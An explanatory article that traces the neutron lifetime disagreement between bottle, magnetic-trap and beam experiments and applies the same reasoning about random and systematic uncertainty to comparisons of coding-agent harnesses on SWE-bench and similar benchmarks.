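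MAMBO II is less open to this suspicion. Like its predecessor MAMBO I, it used Fomblin, but its experimenters removed the fastest neutrons before storage, leaving a margin below the oil's speed limit. A neutron then had to gain enough speed from scattering to cross that margin before it could escape, which took much longer. The first result, 881 ± 3 s, appeared in 2000, several years before Gravitrap's, and the final one, 880.7 ± 1.8 s, appeared in 2010. The final result is 6.9 s below the original MAMBO I result, as expected if fast neutrons had caused the error, but the difference is only about 2 sigma.

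### The dispute over Gravitrap

Lamoreaux thought the error might be in Gravitrap instead. If the frozen walls were mirror-smooth, some neutrons with enough energy to leave through the window could follow regular paths that kept missing it. They would leak out slowly throughout the storage period. Lamoreaux also suggested that neutrons were still gaining small amounts of energy inside the trap, and supported this with a graph of neutrons detected during storage.

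Gravitrap's main protection against error was its short extrapolation, but a leak of this kind could still have affected the result. The extrapolation was short because the storage time was already close to the calculated lifetime. A leak that was similar in both vessels would have shortened both storage times and the calculated lifetime, causing an error like the one in the last row of the invented example.

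Serebrov, Varlamov and colleagues (2007) replied that the graph had never been published and probably came from their logbook. It showed raw counts, which included background from the reactor hall and some fast neutrons still leaving the trap. If neutrons had kept gaining energy, the number reaching the detector would have fallen for 800 seconds or more, at the same rate as the number left in the trap. The team found no such signal and concluded that fewer than six neutrons in a billion gained the necessary energy at each bounce, so the effect on the lifetime was under 0.03 s. Lamoreaux's estimate was about 300 times larger, enough to account for the whole disagreement.

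The team relied on a simulation to judge how smooth the walls were. When 99.9% of the simulated bounces were mirror-like, fast neutrons stayed in the bottle much longer than in the real experiment. The simulation matched the data when about 10% of the bounces were in random directions, and with that much scattering the regular paths would not last.

The reply deals well with the specific mechanisms Lamoreaux proposed, because it uses counts recorded during storage, when a leak would be visible. However, *The Puzzle of Neutron Lifetime* (2009), a review of the experiments, cautions that statistical errors in the measurements limit how precise each test can be. A later gravitational trap from Serebrov's group gave a longer lifetime of 881.5 ± 0.9 s, about 2.5 sigma above the Gravitrap result. The Gravitrap value may therefore have been a little low, though not by enough to support the old average.

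### Traps without walls

The best way to settle a disagreement about wall effects is to use a trap without material walls. A neutron behaves like a tiny magnet, so a magnetic field that grows stronger towards the edge of a trap can push it back, and experimenters don't need to extrapolate to zero wall collisions. If the old bottle results had been right and Gravitrap wrong, magnetic traps should have given a lifetime of about 886 s.

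Magnetic traps gave lifetimes of about 878 s. An early one described by Serebrov and Fomin gave 878.2 ± 1.9 s in 2007. The UCNτ experiment at Los Alamos has since measured the lifetime far more precisely. Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap*, report 877.94 ± 0.37 s from data taken between 2020 and 2022, and 877.82 s from all the experiment's data, with a total uncertainty of about 0.3 s. They used four arrangements of the main detector, partly to check whether changes in the neutrons' motion during storage affected how many they counted.

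Magnetic traps have a problem similar to the one in MAMBO I. Some neutrons have slightly too much energy for the trap but take a long time to escape. *Ultra-cold neutron simulation framework for the free neutron lifetime experiment τSPECT* (2025) describes such neutrons as a main source of systematic uncertainty in bottle experiments, because some of them stay in the trap for about as long as the neutron lifetime before leaking out.

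The τSPECT experiment, at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, is designed to remove these neutrons. Before storage begins, the experimenters move a detector partway into the trap, where it absorbs neutrons with enough energy to reach it. They withdraw it, wait for up to 2,000 seconds, and push it back in to count the remaining neutrons. UCNτ relies on gravity to close the top of its trap, but τSPECT holds neutrons magnetically on every side, so the two may not leak in the same way. CERN Courier reported in January 2026 that τSPECT had recently started taking data. Its physicists aim for an uncertainty below 0.3 s, according to *Fundamental Symmetries II* (2026), a conference programme from the German Physical Society (DPG).

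The magnetic results support the claim that the old bottle values were too high, but they also suggest that the corrections may be incomplete. The Particle Data Group's current average includes five results from traps with material walls. Four of them lie between 880.2 and 882.5 s, a few seconds above the magnetic results, and only the original Gravitrap result is close to 878 s. The scatter is large enough that the group multiplies the uncertainty of its average by 1.8. Wall effects that have not been fully corrected could explain some of the remaining difference.

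### Further from the beam results

Correcting the bottle experiments made them agree better with each other and worse with the beams. MAMBO I's original result was 0.5 s below today's beam average of 888.1 s, but the corrected result by Steyerl and colleagues is 5.6 s below it. For the experiment by Arzumanov and colleagues, the difference grew from 2.7 to 6.5 s. In *New evaluation of neutron lifetime from UCN storage experiments and beam experiments*, Serebrov and Fomin (2011) averaged the bottle and beam results separately after the corrections, found a gap of 3.3 sigma, and called it an independent problem.

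A disagreement between bottle experiments exposed the errors. Comparing the older bottle results with beam results would not have revealed them, because the errors had pushed the bottle values towards the beam values. The two methods had agreed partly because of these errors, and while they agreed, physicists had little reason to look for errors.

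## The unexplained gap between bottle and beam

After the magnetic traps confirmed the shorter lifetime, physicists looked for an error in the beam result of about 888 s. The beam average comes from only two proton-counting experiments, one at the Institut Laue-Langevin and a more precise one at NIST. Caylor and colleagues describe the two as very similar in design, so they could share an error. Mishima (2025) gives the NIST result as 887.7 ± 1.2 (random) ± 1.9 (systematic) s. It comes from a 2013 reanalysis of data the NIST team had collected about ten years earlier.

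### Counting protons at NIST

The NIST trap is a row of 16 gold-coated quartz rings inside a superconducting magnet, and the neutron beam passes through the middle of them. The first three rings carry 800 volts and form the "door". Three more, further along, form the "mirror". The rings in between are at zero volts. When a neutron decays there, the proton it produces has too little energy to get past either end.

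After about ten milliseconds, the experimenters lower the door and tilt the voltage slightly along the rings. The protons follow the magnetic field to a silicon detector. They are too slow to cross the thin inactive layer on its surface, so the experimenters hold the detector at around −30,000 volts to accelerate them through it. They then flush the trap and start again. Only a few protons arrive per second.

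Further down the beam, four detectors surround the thin lithium-6 layer that serves as the neutron monitor. A slow neutron spends longer in the trap than a fast one and is more likely to decay there. The lithium is also more likely to capture it, by the same factor. When the experimenters divide one count by the other, the neutron's speed cancels:

proton rate / lithium rate = ε_p (nl + L_end) / (ε₀ v₀ τ).

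Here τ is the lifetime, n is the number of rings between the door and the mirror, and l is the length of one ring with its spacer. ε_p is the fraction of protons that the detector registers, and ε₀ is the efficiency of the neutron monitor at a reference speed v₀ of 2,200 metres per second.

L_end represents the two ends of the trap. The voltage changes gradually near the door and the mirror, and some protons that start there escape. This loss is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every trap length because the rings are nearly identical. The experimenters therefore move the mirror to change n, repeat the measurement, and plot the ratio against n. Suppose a ten-ring trap yields 70 more protons than a three-ring trap for the same number of neutrons. Those 70 protons must come from the seven extra rings, because the loss at the ends is the same in both traps. The slope of the line gives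 the lifetime, and L_end affects only the line's height.

Varying the trap length does not reveal an error that removes the same share of protons at every length, and a loss of just over 1% would account for the whole gap.

One known loss of this kind happens at the detector, where between 0.2% and 2% of protons, depending on the detector, bounce off or deposit too little energy to register. The NIST team repeated the measurement with several detector voltages and thicknesses of gold on the detector. They plotted the measured lifetime against the calculated share of protons that bounced, then extended a straight line to zero. The measured lifetimes ran from 903 s down to 886 s, so the extrapolation covers a wider range than the gap between the methods. In *Comments on Systematic Effects in the NIST Beam Neutron Lifetime Experiment*, Wietfeldt, Biswas and colleagues (2022) call the extrapolation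 "a systematic weakness of the experiment" but stand by their uncertainty of 0.4 s for it.

Treating this loss differently would not necessarily narrow the gap. Serebrov, Chaikovskii and colleagues (2020), in *Search for explanation of the neutron lifetime anomaly*, argued that a straight line was unjustified and simulated each detector separately. Their result was 888.2 s, about 2 s further from the bottle results. The NIST team rejected this simulation because it left out details such as the shape of the magnetic field, but both groups agreed that almost no protons miss the detector altogether.

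### Protons lost to leftover gas

Serebrov and colleagues thought the most likely error was in the trap's vacuum. A trapped proton can take an electron from a molecule of leftover gas, a process called charge exchange. The proton becomes a neutral hydrogen atom and escapes, while the molecule stays in the trap as an ion. When the door opens, the ion travels to the detector in the proton's place. A light hydrogen ion usually registers, but a heavy ion such as carbon monoxide often stops in the detector's inactive layer, so the experimenters miss a decay.

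Nobody had measured the gas inside the trap. A gauge in a warmer part of the apparatus had indicated about a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. Serebrov and colleagues assumed that gas drifted from there into the trap, cooled and became denser. They took its composition from typical vacuum chambers with the same kind of pump. With the trap at 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero), the error depended heavily on which gases remained:

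| Gas in the trap | Error in the lifetime |
|---|---|
| Typical mixture, nothing frozen | about 11 s |
| Water and carbon dioxide frozen | 4 to 10 s, depending on the detector |
| Hydrogen only, all ions arriving in time | 0.13 s |
| Hydrogen only, most ions arriving too late | 3.4 s |

The full mixture would remove the whole gap, but Serebrov and colleagues found evidence against it in the NIST data. Heavy ions cross a thin layer of gold more easily than a thick one, so the error should have differed between detectors by up to 9 s, but the measured lifetimes showed no such pattern. The group concluded that much of the heavy gas had probably frozen onto the cold surfaces.

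The NIST team had already made this point about an earlier version of the proposal, which relied on heavier gases. Wietfeldt, Biswas and colleagues (2020) explained in *A Comment on "The possible explanation of neutron lifetime beam anomaly"* that the trap sits inside a steel tube at about 8 K. Molecules of most gases stick to a surface that cold after a few collisions, so the tube works as a pump. Of the common gases, only hydrogen, helium and neon would remain in significant amounts, and the team had no reason to expect neon.

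That left hydrogen, for which the size of the error depends on timing. Serebrov and colleagues estimated that 73% of the hydrogen ions would reach the detector after the interval for counting protons, during the interval for measuring background. Because the experimenters subtract the background from the proton count, each late ion would lower the final count more than a missing one would. This raised the estimated error from 0.13 to 3.4 s, and a pressure 2.6 times higher than the gauge reading would have closed the gap. The group considered this the most probable explanation.

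Wietfeldt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this estimate used the wrong geometry and that the hydrogen ions would arrive slightly later than the protons but still within the counting interval. The original data showed no sign of these ions. Newer data from nearly the same apparatus did show some, but even the highest level seen would have changed the lifetime by less than 1 s.

Caylor and colleagues, a group that includes members of the NIST team, later published those newer data, recorded between 2018 and 2020. Hydrogen ions start out almost at rest, so their arrival time depends on the voltage that pushes them out of the trap. The researchers found a late bump in the arrival times that moved when they changed this voltage, as a simulation of hydrogen ions predicted. The bump grew when they opened windows that let in more gas and when they held the protons for longer. It was absent in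 March 2020, when the vacuum contained more gas overall but much less hydrogen than in January.

So charge exchange happens in this kind of trap. It has little effect on the lifetime because the detector registers most hydrogen ions almost as reliably as protons. Up to 5% of the trapped particles in these data were hydrogen ions, which would change the lifetime by only about 0.5 s with a typical detector. The researchers then searched the original data for hydrogen ions and found none, though they could have detected a share of about 1%. At most, hydrogen could have shifted the published lifetime by 0.3 s.

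This is strong evidence against the hydrogen explanation, because the researchers varied the amount of gas instead of assuming it. The evidence on heavier gases is less direct. Wietfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that gas could seep from surfaces inside the trap, and that a few molecules from the warm region could fly straight in without touching the cold tube. Ions of nitrogen or methane would be hard to detect. The lack of a difference between detectors is evidence against a large effect, but nobody measured the gas in the original trap while that was still possible.

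### Counting electrons at J-PARC

The J-PARC experiment keeps the neutron beam but replaces the proton trap, the silicon detector and the lithium monitor. Fuwa and colleagues cut the beam into bunches 40 cm long and send each through a metre-long chamber of helium and carbon dioxide. They count only while the whole bunch is inside. When a neutron decays, the electron it emits leaves a trail of charge in the gas, which wires detect.

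The gas also contains a small, known amount of helium-3, a rare form of helium that captures neutrons. The chamber records these captures too, so a single detector counts both the decays and the neutrons. The lifetime is

τ = (captures / decays) / (ρσv₀),

after correcting each count for detection efficiency. In this formula ρ is the density of helium-3, and σ measures how readily it captures a neutron moving at the reference speed v₀. Suppose helium-3 would take 73 s on average to capture a neutron, and captures outnumber decays twelve to one. The lifetime is then 12 × 73 s, or 876 s.

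The team analysed the data blind. They altered the value of ρ by a hidden random amount of up to ±10%, which could shift the lifetime by almost 90 s. They removed the alteration only after settling their methods, so nobody could steer the result towards the beam or the bottle value. The physicists who corrected the old bottle experiments did not have this protection.

The J-PARC result was 877.2 ± 1.7 (random) +4.0/−3.6 (systematic) s. It agrees with the bottle experiments and is 10.8 s, or 2.3 sigma, below the proton-counting average. If both the J-PARC and bottle results are right, the error is probably in a part of the proton-counting method that J-PARC replaced. The proton trap and its detector are obvious candidates, and so is the lithium monitor, because J-PARC also counts neutrons differently.

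In the J-PARC experiment, however, some neutrons scatter off the gas and strike the walls, producing gamma rays that can knock electrons loose and imitate a decay. If 1% of the apparent decays were background that the team had failed to subtract, the measured lifetime would be about 9 s too short, and a true lifetime equal to the beam value would look like a bottle value.

The team found four to five times as much of this background as their simulations predicted. At the higher of two gas pressures, it amounted to about 5% of the decay count. They suspect that neutrons leaked through gaps in the chamber's lining, but they are not sure. To subtract the background, they fitted a model of the gamma rays to tracks outside the region where decays occur. The fit was good, and they put the uncertainty from this background at no more than 2 s.

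The results from the four running conditions, which combine two gas pressures with an old and a new bunching device, also disagree. The higher pressure with the old device gave 870.9 s, and the lower pressure with the new one gave 884.8 s. The difference of 13.9 s is larger than the gap the experiment is meant to explain.

Chi-squared is a standard measure of such scatter. To calculate it, you divide each result's distance from the average by the result's uncertainty, square the answers and add them up. Four results with one average have three degrees of freedom, so chi-squared should be around 3. Here it was 15.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 800 experiments. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because an unknown error affects a blind analysis just as much as an open one.

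A common remedy is to enlarge the random uncertainty until it accounts for the scatter. Here that would raise it from 1.7 to about 4 s and reduce the disagreement with the proton-counting average to below 2 sigma. Even without that adjustment, the J-PARC result has little influence on a combined beam average. Fuwa and colleagues calculate that including it lowers the average to 886.0 ± 1.8 s, still 4.0 sigma from the bottle value. The J-PARC result makes an error in the proton-counting experiments more likely, but it is too imprecise to establish one.

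### Could the methods be measuring different things?

If about 1.2% of neutrons decayed without producing a proton, that would explain the gap without any experimental error, because only the bottle experiments would count those decays.

Standard physics includes one such decay. Occasionally the new proton and electron stay together as a hydrogen atom, which is neutral and escapes the trap. But this happens in only about four decays in a million, some 3,000 times too rarely to explain the gap. More speculatively, some neutrons might decay into dark matter particles, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Physicists have looked for the gamma rays or electron–positron pairs that some versions of this decay would produce, and for a similar decay in helium-6 nuclei. Silagadze reports that these experiments, together with the properties of neutron stars, severely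 constrain many of the proposed decays.

The J-PARC result also counts against them. A decay that produced neither a proton nor an electron would go undetected in both kinds of beam experiment, so counting electrons should also have given about 888 s.

Mirror neutrons might not have this problem. In this theory, ordinary particles have unseen "mirror" partners, and a neutron can turn into its partner and back. If the two differ in energy by about 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, a magnetic field of several tesla would make the change much more likely. The NIST trap has a field of 4.6 tesla, and J-PARC has no such trap. About 1% of the neutrons in the NIST trap would have to be in mirror form, where their decays would leave no visible proton. They would also have to change back before reaching the neutron monitor, because otherwise the monitor would miss them too and the ratio of protons to neutrons would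 hardly change.

Experimenters can test for mirror neutrons by placing a barrier in a neutron beam. The barrier stops ordinary neutrons, but a mirror neutron would pass through and might turn back into an ordinary one on the other side. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran such a search to test whether mirror neutrons explain the lifetime gap. Silagadze describes the resulting limits on the theory as stringent.

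A newer search at PSI bears less directly on the neutron lifetime. Ayres, Berezhiani and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Laboratory constraints on peV-scale mass splitting between ordinary and sterile neutron states*. They stored ultracold neutrons in a steel vessel for three minutes at a time and checked whether more disappeared at some magnetic field settings than at others. They compared 832 pairs of settings and found no such effect. But the search only covered energy differences up to 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, several thousand times smaller than the one proposed to explain the lifetime gap.

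Another proposal is that new neutrons differ from old ones. Beam experiments observe neutrons roughly 2 to 25 milliseconds after they leave the reactor core, while bottle experiments observe them more than 300 seconds after they form. Koch and Hummel suggested in 2024 that some neutrons start in an excited state, in which they decay more slowly, and later drop to the normal state by emitting a gamma ray. Beam experiments would then measure a longer lifetime.

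A search with the UCNτ apparatus limits the excited state's lifetime to less than 139 s. Silagadze argues that the early universe rules out the remaining possibilities. About one second after the Big Bang, the universe was far hotter than needed to excite neutrons, so at least as many would have been in the excited state as in the normal one. This would have at least roughly doubled the total number of neutrons. Nearly all the neutrons that survived the next few minutes ended up in helium, so helium would have made up at least 46% of ordinary matter by mass, but astronomers measure about 24.5%. The argument applies to the standard version of the proposal, and a more complicated version might avoid it.

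These explanations failed different tests, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. Caylor and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the exotic explanations has compelling support.

### Helium and the axial coupling

The amount of helium from the early universe also gives an estimate of the neutron lifetime. If neutrons lived longer, more of them would have survived to form helium nuclei. The helium share rises roughly as the lifetime to the power 0.73. A lifetime of 878 s gives a predicted share of about 0.247, and 888 s gives about 0.249.

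Astronomers using the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona measured a helium mass fraction of 0.2458 ± 0.0013 in gas from galaxies that contain very few heavier elements. Loverde and colleagues convert this into a neutron lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 s, which is within 1 sigma of the bottle average and 2.4 sigma below the proton-counting average. The estimate doesn't depend on traps or neutron detectors, but it assumes that no unknown physics affected the production of helium, so it can't serve as an unbiased test of theories that change how neutrons behave.

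A more precise check uses the standard theory of neutron decay. Czarnecki, Marciano and Sirlin (2018), in *Neutron Lifetime and Axial Coupling Connection*, give the relation

|V_ud|² τ (1 + 3g_A²) = 4,908.6 ± 1.9 s.

The axial coupling, g_A, is the size of the ratio λ. Physicists can measure it by aligning neutron spins and recording how unevenly the electrons come out. They get V_ud, the strength of the link between two types of quark, from the decays of certain nuclei. Silagadze prints the relation without |V_ud|², although a more basic formula in the paper's appendix includes it. Leaving it out would make the predicted lifetime about 45 s too short.

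Czarnecki and colleagues used a value of V_ud that gives τ(1 + 3g_A²) = 5,172.0 s. Their average of recent measurements of g_A, 1.2755 ± 0.0011, then gives a lifetime of 879.5 ± 1.3 s, which is close to the bottle results and about 3.6 sigma below the beam average. This agreement with the bottle results is also evidence against missing decays, because the relation predicts only the rate of ordinary decay. If some other decay added 1% to the losses in bottles, the prediction should match the beam value.

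The weak point is the value of g_A. Measurements from before 2002 averaged 1.2637, which would give a lifetime of about 893 s, even longer than the beam value. Czarnecki and colleagues preferred the newer measurements partly because they were more precise and partly because they fitted the bottle lifetime, so the agreement with the bottles is not fully independent.

J-PARC, the helium share and the newer values of g_A all agree better with the bottle result than with the beam average. All three comparisons use the same beam average, which depends mostly on the NIST experiment, so their disagreements with it are not three separate pieces of evidence of equal weight. If the NIST result is too high, that single error accounts for all three disagreements.

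### Where the experiments stand

More precise bottle measurements will do little to explain the gap, because almost all of its uncertainty comes from the beam measurements. A member of the UCNτ team told Los Alamos National Laboratory that they had taken the current design "as far as it can go". The planned upgrade, UCNτ+, and the τSPECT experiment at PSI can still test whether the magnetic traps share an error. CERN Courier explains that τSPECT loads its neutrons differently, by flipping their spins twice on the way into the trap.

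The next experiment at J-PARC, LiNA, will add a magnetic field to the gas chamber. Fuwa and colleagues expect this to reduce the background by a factor of 50 and the measurement time by two-thirds. If the unexplained background caused the results to differ between running conditions, LiNA should largely remove that difference.

Other groups are planning experiments that combine parts of the two methods. PENeLOPE, which Caylor and colleagues list among the novel approaches, would store neutrons in a magnetic trap and extract the protons from their decays. Abele and colleagues describe a proposal to send a pulsed neutron beam through superfluid helium. Spacecraft can also estimate the lifetime from the number of neutrons at different heights above a planet or the Moon, but not yet precisely enough to help.

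The NIST experiment has had the longest interruption. In February 2021, a fuel element that workers had not latched into place partly melted, and the reactor that supplies the neutrons shut down for five and a half years. *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure* (Feder, 2026) reports that the reactor restarted in August 2026 and that the facility planned to admit outside users in late November. Some of those users worry that a proposed budget cut will limit the reactor's operating hours.

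The NIST team had not reported a lifetime from its 2018–2020 data by August 2025. Its planned successor experiment, BL3, will have a much larger detector that catches protons when they bounce and fall back, so the extrapolation should be far shorter. The team also wants to vary how long it holds the protons, from 1 to 100 milliseconds, because if protons are disappearing in the trap, the measured lifetime should rise with the holding time. The original trap became unstable after 10 milliseconds, but the newer version can hold protons for more than ten times as long.

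## Telling a harness difference from run-to-run variation

The neutron gap is about five times its combined uncertainty, so physicists can be fairly sure that it isn't random error. To judge a gap between two harnesses in the same way, testers need to know how much a score varies when they rerun the same configuration, but most published scores come from a single run.

### Ten runs with nothing changed

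In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choice of each token. Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of an unchanged configuration will differ by more than 2.1 points about a third of the time, and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty.

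Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and this occasionally changes a token. In two such runs, a model wrote the same 93 tokens about a task in Django, a framework for building websites. In one run it then chose to "search for the Paginator class", which led to a search of a single file and a fix in the wrong place. In the other it chose to "check the Django source code", which led to a search of the whole directory and a fix that worked. Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings.

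Results on single tasks vary much more between runs than the overall score does. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, passed 34.4% of tasks in an average run. If it attempted every task five times, it would pass 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the tasks would pass in some runs and fail in others. The score changes by only a few points because most of these gains and losses cancel. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports the same pattern for an older model, GPT-4, which scored between 17.3% and 18.7% across six runs but passed 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

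### Counting flips

A flip is a task that a model passes in one run and fails in another. The standard way to compare two runs on the same tasks is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. Liu and Han applied it to Claude Opus 5.5 on the 391 tasks that the model completed in all three of their harnesses. Here are the results for two of them:

| | Passed in mini-SWE-agent | Failed in mini-SWE-agent |
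|---|---|---|
| Passed in Claude Code | 361 | 11 |
| Failed in Claude Code | 3 | 16 |

The model passed 372 tasks in Claude Code and 364 in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 2.0 points. The outcome was the same in both harnesses on 377 tasks. Of the other 14, the model passed 11 only in Claude Code and 3 only in mini-SWE-agent. If neither harness were better, each of these 14 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. Fourteen coin tosses split 11–3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and it is slightly above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers conventionally call a result significant.

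Using the same tasks in both harnesses makes the comparison more precise because task difficulty cancels, much as the true lifetime T cancels when physicists subtract one neutron result from another. The standard uncertainty of the difference is about 1 point, but it would have been about 1.7 points if the two scores had come from different sets of 391 tasks.

Liu and Han compared three pairs of harnesses, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear significant by chance. They corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, raising it from 0.057 to 0.17.

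The test is also easy to apply to the results in *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which models build software projects from scratch. GPT-6 Astra passed 15 of 17 tasks in the Codex harness and 12 in OpenCode. The outcomes differed on five tasks, four of which passed only in Codex. Five fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time, so the gap of almost 18 percentage points is weak evidence of a harness effect. *Zero2Repo* acknowledges that the gap mixes the effect of the harness with variation between runs.

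### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han compared harness differences directly with reruns. They used 492 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out eight that need a public web service for scoring. They divided the tasks into hard45, the 45 that annotators expected to take more than an hour, and pool447, the other 447, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted hard45 in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and four of them also attempted pool447. The researchers reran every model on hard45 in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three. The models had no web access, so they couldn't look up the published fixes.

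On hard45, the median share of tasks that flipped was 13% between reruns (22 pairs), 13% when the harness changed (21 changes) and 26% when the model changed (70 changes). The rerun figure includes many runs of two unusually consistent Claude models. Without them, reruns flipped 15.6% of tasks, slightly more than a change of harness did.

The flip rate can miss a small but consistent difference between harnesses, though. If a harness made a model slightly worse at every task, more flips would go against that harness, but the total number of flips would hardly change. Liu and Han therefore also checked whether the same harness kept winning the same tasks. For two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model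 won both times in 10 of 15 cases. This would be expected if the models really differ in which tasks they can do, but 15 cases are too few to establish that they do.

The models also tended to edit the same files whichever harness they ran in. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the files edited in two attempts at a task, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average overlap was 0.80 when nothing changed between attempts, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

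No harness was best overall. Each of the three had the highest score on hard45 for two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model. Some gaps disappeared on a rerun. On the first run, HY4-Preview passed 26 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, a gap of 11 percentage points. On the second run, it passed 24 in all three harnesses.

A larger set of tasks did not prevent this problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted pool447 twice in each harness, with these results out of 445:

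| Harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 368 | 374 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 368 | 360 |
| OpenCode | 369 | 375 |

In the first run, the three harnesses were within one task of each other. In the second, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a significant difference even after Holm's correction (p = 0.024). If the researchers had done only this run, they could have reported a harness effect. Combining the two runs reduced the difference to 1.8 points and raised the corrected p-value to 0.16.

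The rerun removed the evidence for a gap of three or four points between the two harnesses, but it doesn't show that they are equally good for that model. The 90% interval for the combined difference runs from 0.4 to 3.2 points in favour of OpenCode, so a small effect remains quite plausible.

Because an insignificant result can mean only that there were too few tasks, Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference would still be consistent with their data. Four models and three pairs of harnesses gave twelve comparisons on pool447. In eight of them, the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. The other four all compared OpenCode with another harness on one of the Qwen models. Liu and Han had planned a limit of 10 points and changed it to 5 after the first runs on pool447. This made the test harder to pass, so the change is less worrying than choosing a threshold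 after collecting data usually is.

Averaging over the four models gave a tighter bound. Scores were 0.2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. But two of the models did 1.4 and 1.8 points worse in Claude Code, and the other two did 1.6 and 2.0 points better, so the average is a poor guide to the difference for any particular model.

Two gaps were too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation. On pool447, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, which Liu and Han link to responses cut off at a length limit. The model ran only once in each harness, but the gap is well above what they could expect from chance. On hard45, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 tasks in each of its two OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23.

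The second gap appeared again in reruns, but its size is still uncertain. It was the largest of 21 gaps on hard45, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Rerunning the same 45 tasks also can't show whether those tasks happen to suit OpenCode. On pool447, the same model scored 1.8 points higher in OpenCode, as described above.

Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals ruled out differences of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, the model's score in Claude Code was the highest of any harness in the first run and the lowest in the second.

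### Why 45 tasks are too few

McNemar's test depends on the number of flips, so a small set of tasks can't provide much evidence even when the gap looks large. If 14% of the tasks flip, as Liu and Han assume, 45 tasks produce about six flips. Six is the fewest that can give a significant result at the 5% level, and only if they all go the same way. Six coin tosses all land the same way 3.1% of the time, while five do so 6.3% of the time.

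The number of flips also varies and reaches six in only 62% of experiments, so the researchers would miss the difference in more than a third of them even if every flip favoured the same harness. They would detect a real difference of 13 points, or about six tasks, only half the time.

With 445 tasks, there are about 62 flips, and a split of 40 to 22 is enough for significance, a gap of 18 tasks or 4 points. To be detected reliably, the true difference has to be a little larger, because chance sometimes shrinks the observed gap. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a true difference of about 5 points four times in five. The test can detect smaller differences when fewer tasks flip, such as 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose results flipped on only 7 or 8% of tasks.

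Adding runs helps, as does adding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified 80% of the time takes about nine runs of each configuration, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because quadrupling the runs only halves the uncertainty in the average score.

Many harness comparisons are much smaller than this. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once in each of three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The largest gap was 8 points, or four tasks, for MiniMax M2.5, which passed 38% of the tasks in a harness called Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for that gap ran from 0 to 18 points. For the other model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, no gap was larger than 2 points. The paper's breakdown of outcomes also lists 17 passes for MiniMax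 M2.5 in Goose, although 38% of 50 is 19, and a discrepancy of two tasks matters when the largest gap is only four.

Fifty tasks were more than enough to compare token use. Vats and Golev found that both models used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task in OpenCode as in Goose, a far larger difference than chance could explain.

A gap of a few points is more convincing on a large benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi harness than in the other two. If 14% of the tasks flipped, the standard uncertainty of such a gap would be about 1.5 points, so even the 5.8-point gap would be nearly 4 sigma.

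### An uncertainty list for a benchmark score

Reruns reveal only random error, so they would not detect a harness that consistently cuts off good answers. Physicists account for such errors by stating a separate systematic uncertainty. For the UCNτ neutron lifetime, Musedinovic and colleagues report a random uncertainty of 0.22 s and a systematic uncertainty of +0.20/−0.17 s. They list eight effects that contribute to the systematic uncertainty, each with its own correction and uncertainty.

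The largest uncertainty on their list, 0.16 s, comes from a choice they made in the analysis. Neutrons produce faint flashes in the detector, and the team had to decide how many particles of light, within how short a time, should count as one neutron. They tried different rules and used the spread of the resulting lifetimes as the uncertainty. Three of the other effects are uncertain in only one direction. For example, neutrons that gained energy and escaped could only have made the measured lifetime too short. The list for Gravitrap by Serebrov and colleagues includes 0.058 s for not knowing the dimensions of the trap to better than a millimetre.

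Benchmark scores rarely come with anything similar. Executive Gov reports that draft guidance from NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, but the usual formulas for these cover only random error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated a test in which the score also depended on the prompt's wording, the temperature and which AI model did the marking. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it 42% of the time at best. With more test items, this fell to 7%, because the intervals became narrower without moving closer to the true value. These numbers don't apply to SWE-bench, which uses ordinary software tests for marking, but any fixed choice that shifts a score will have the same kind of effect.

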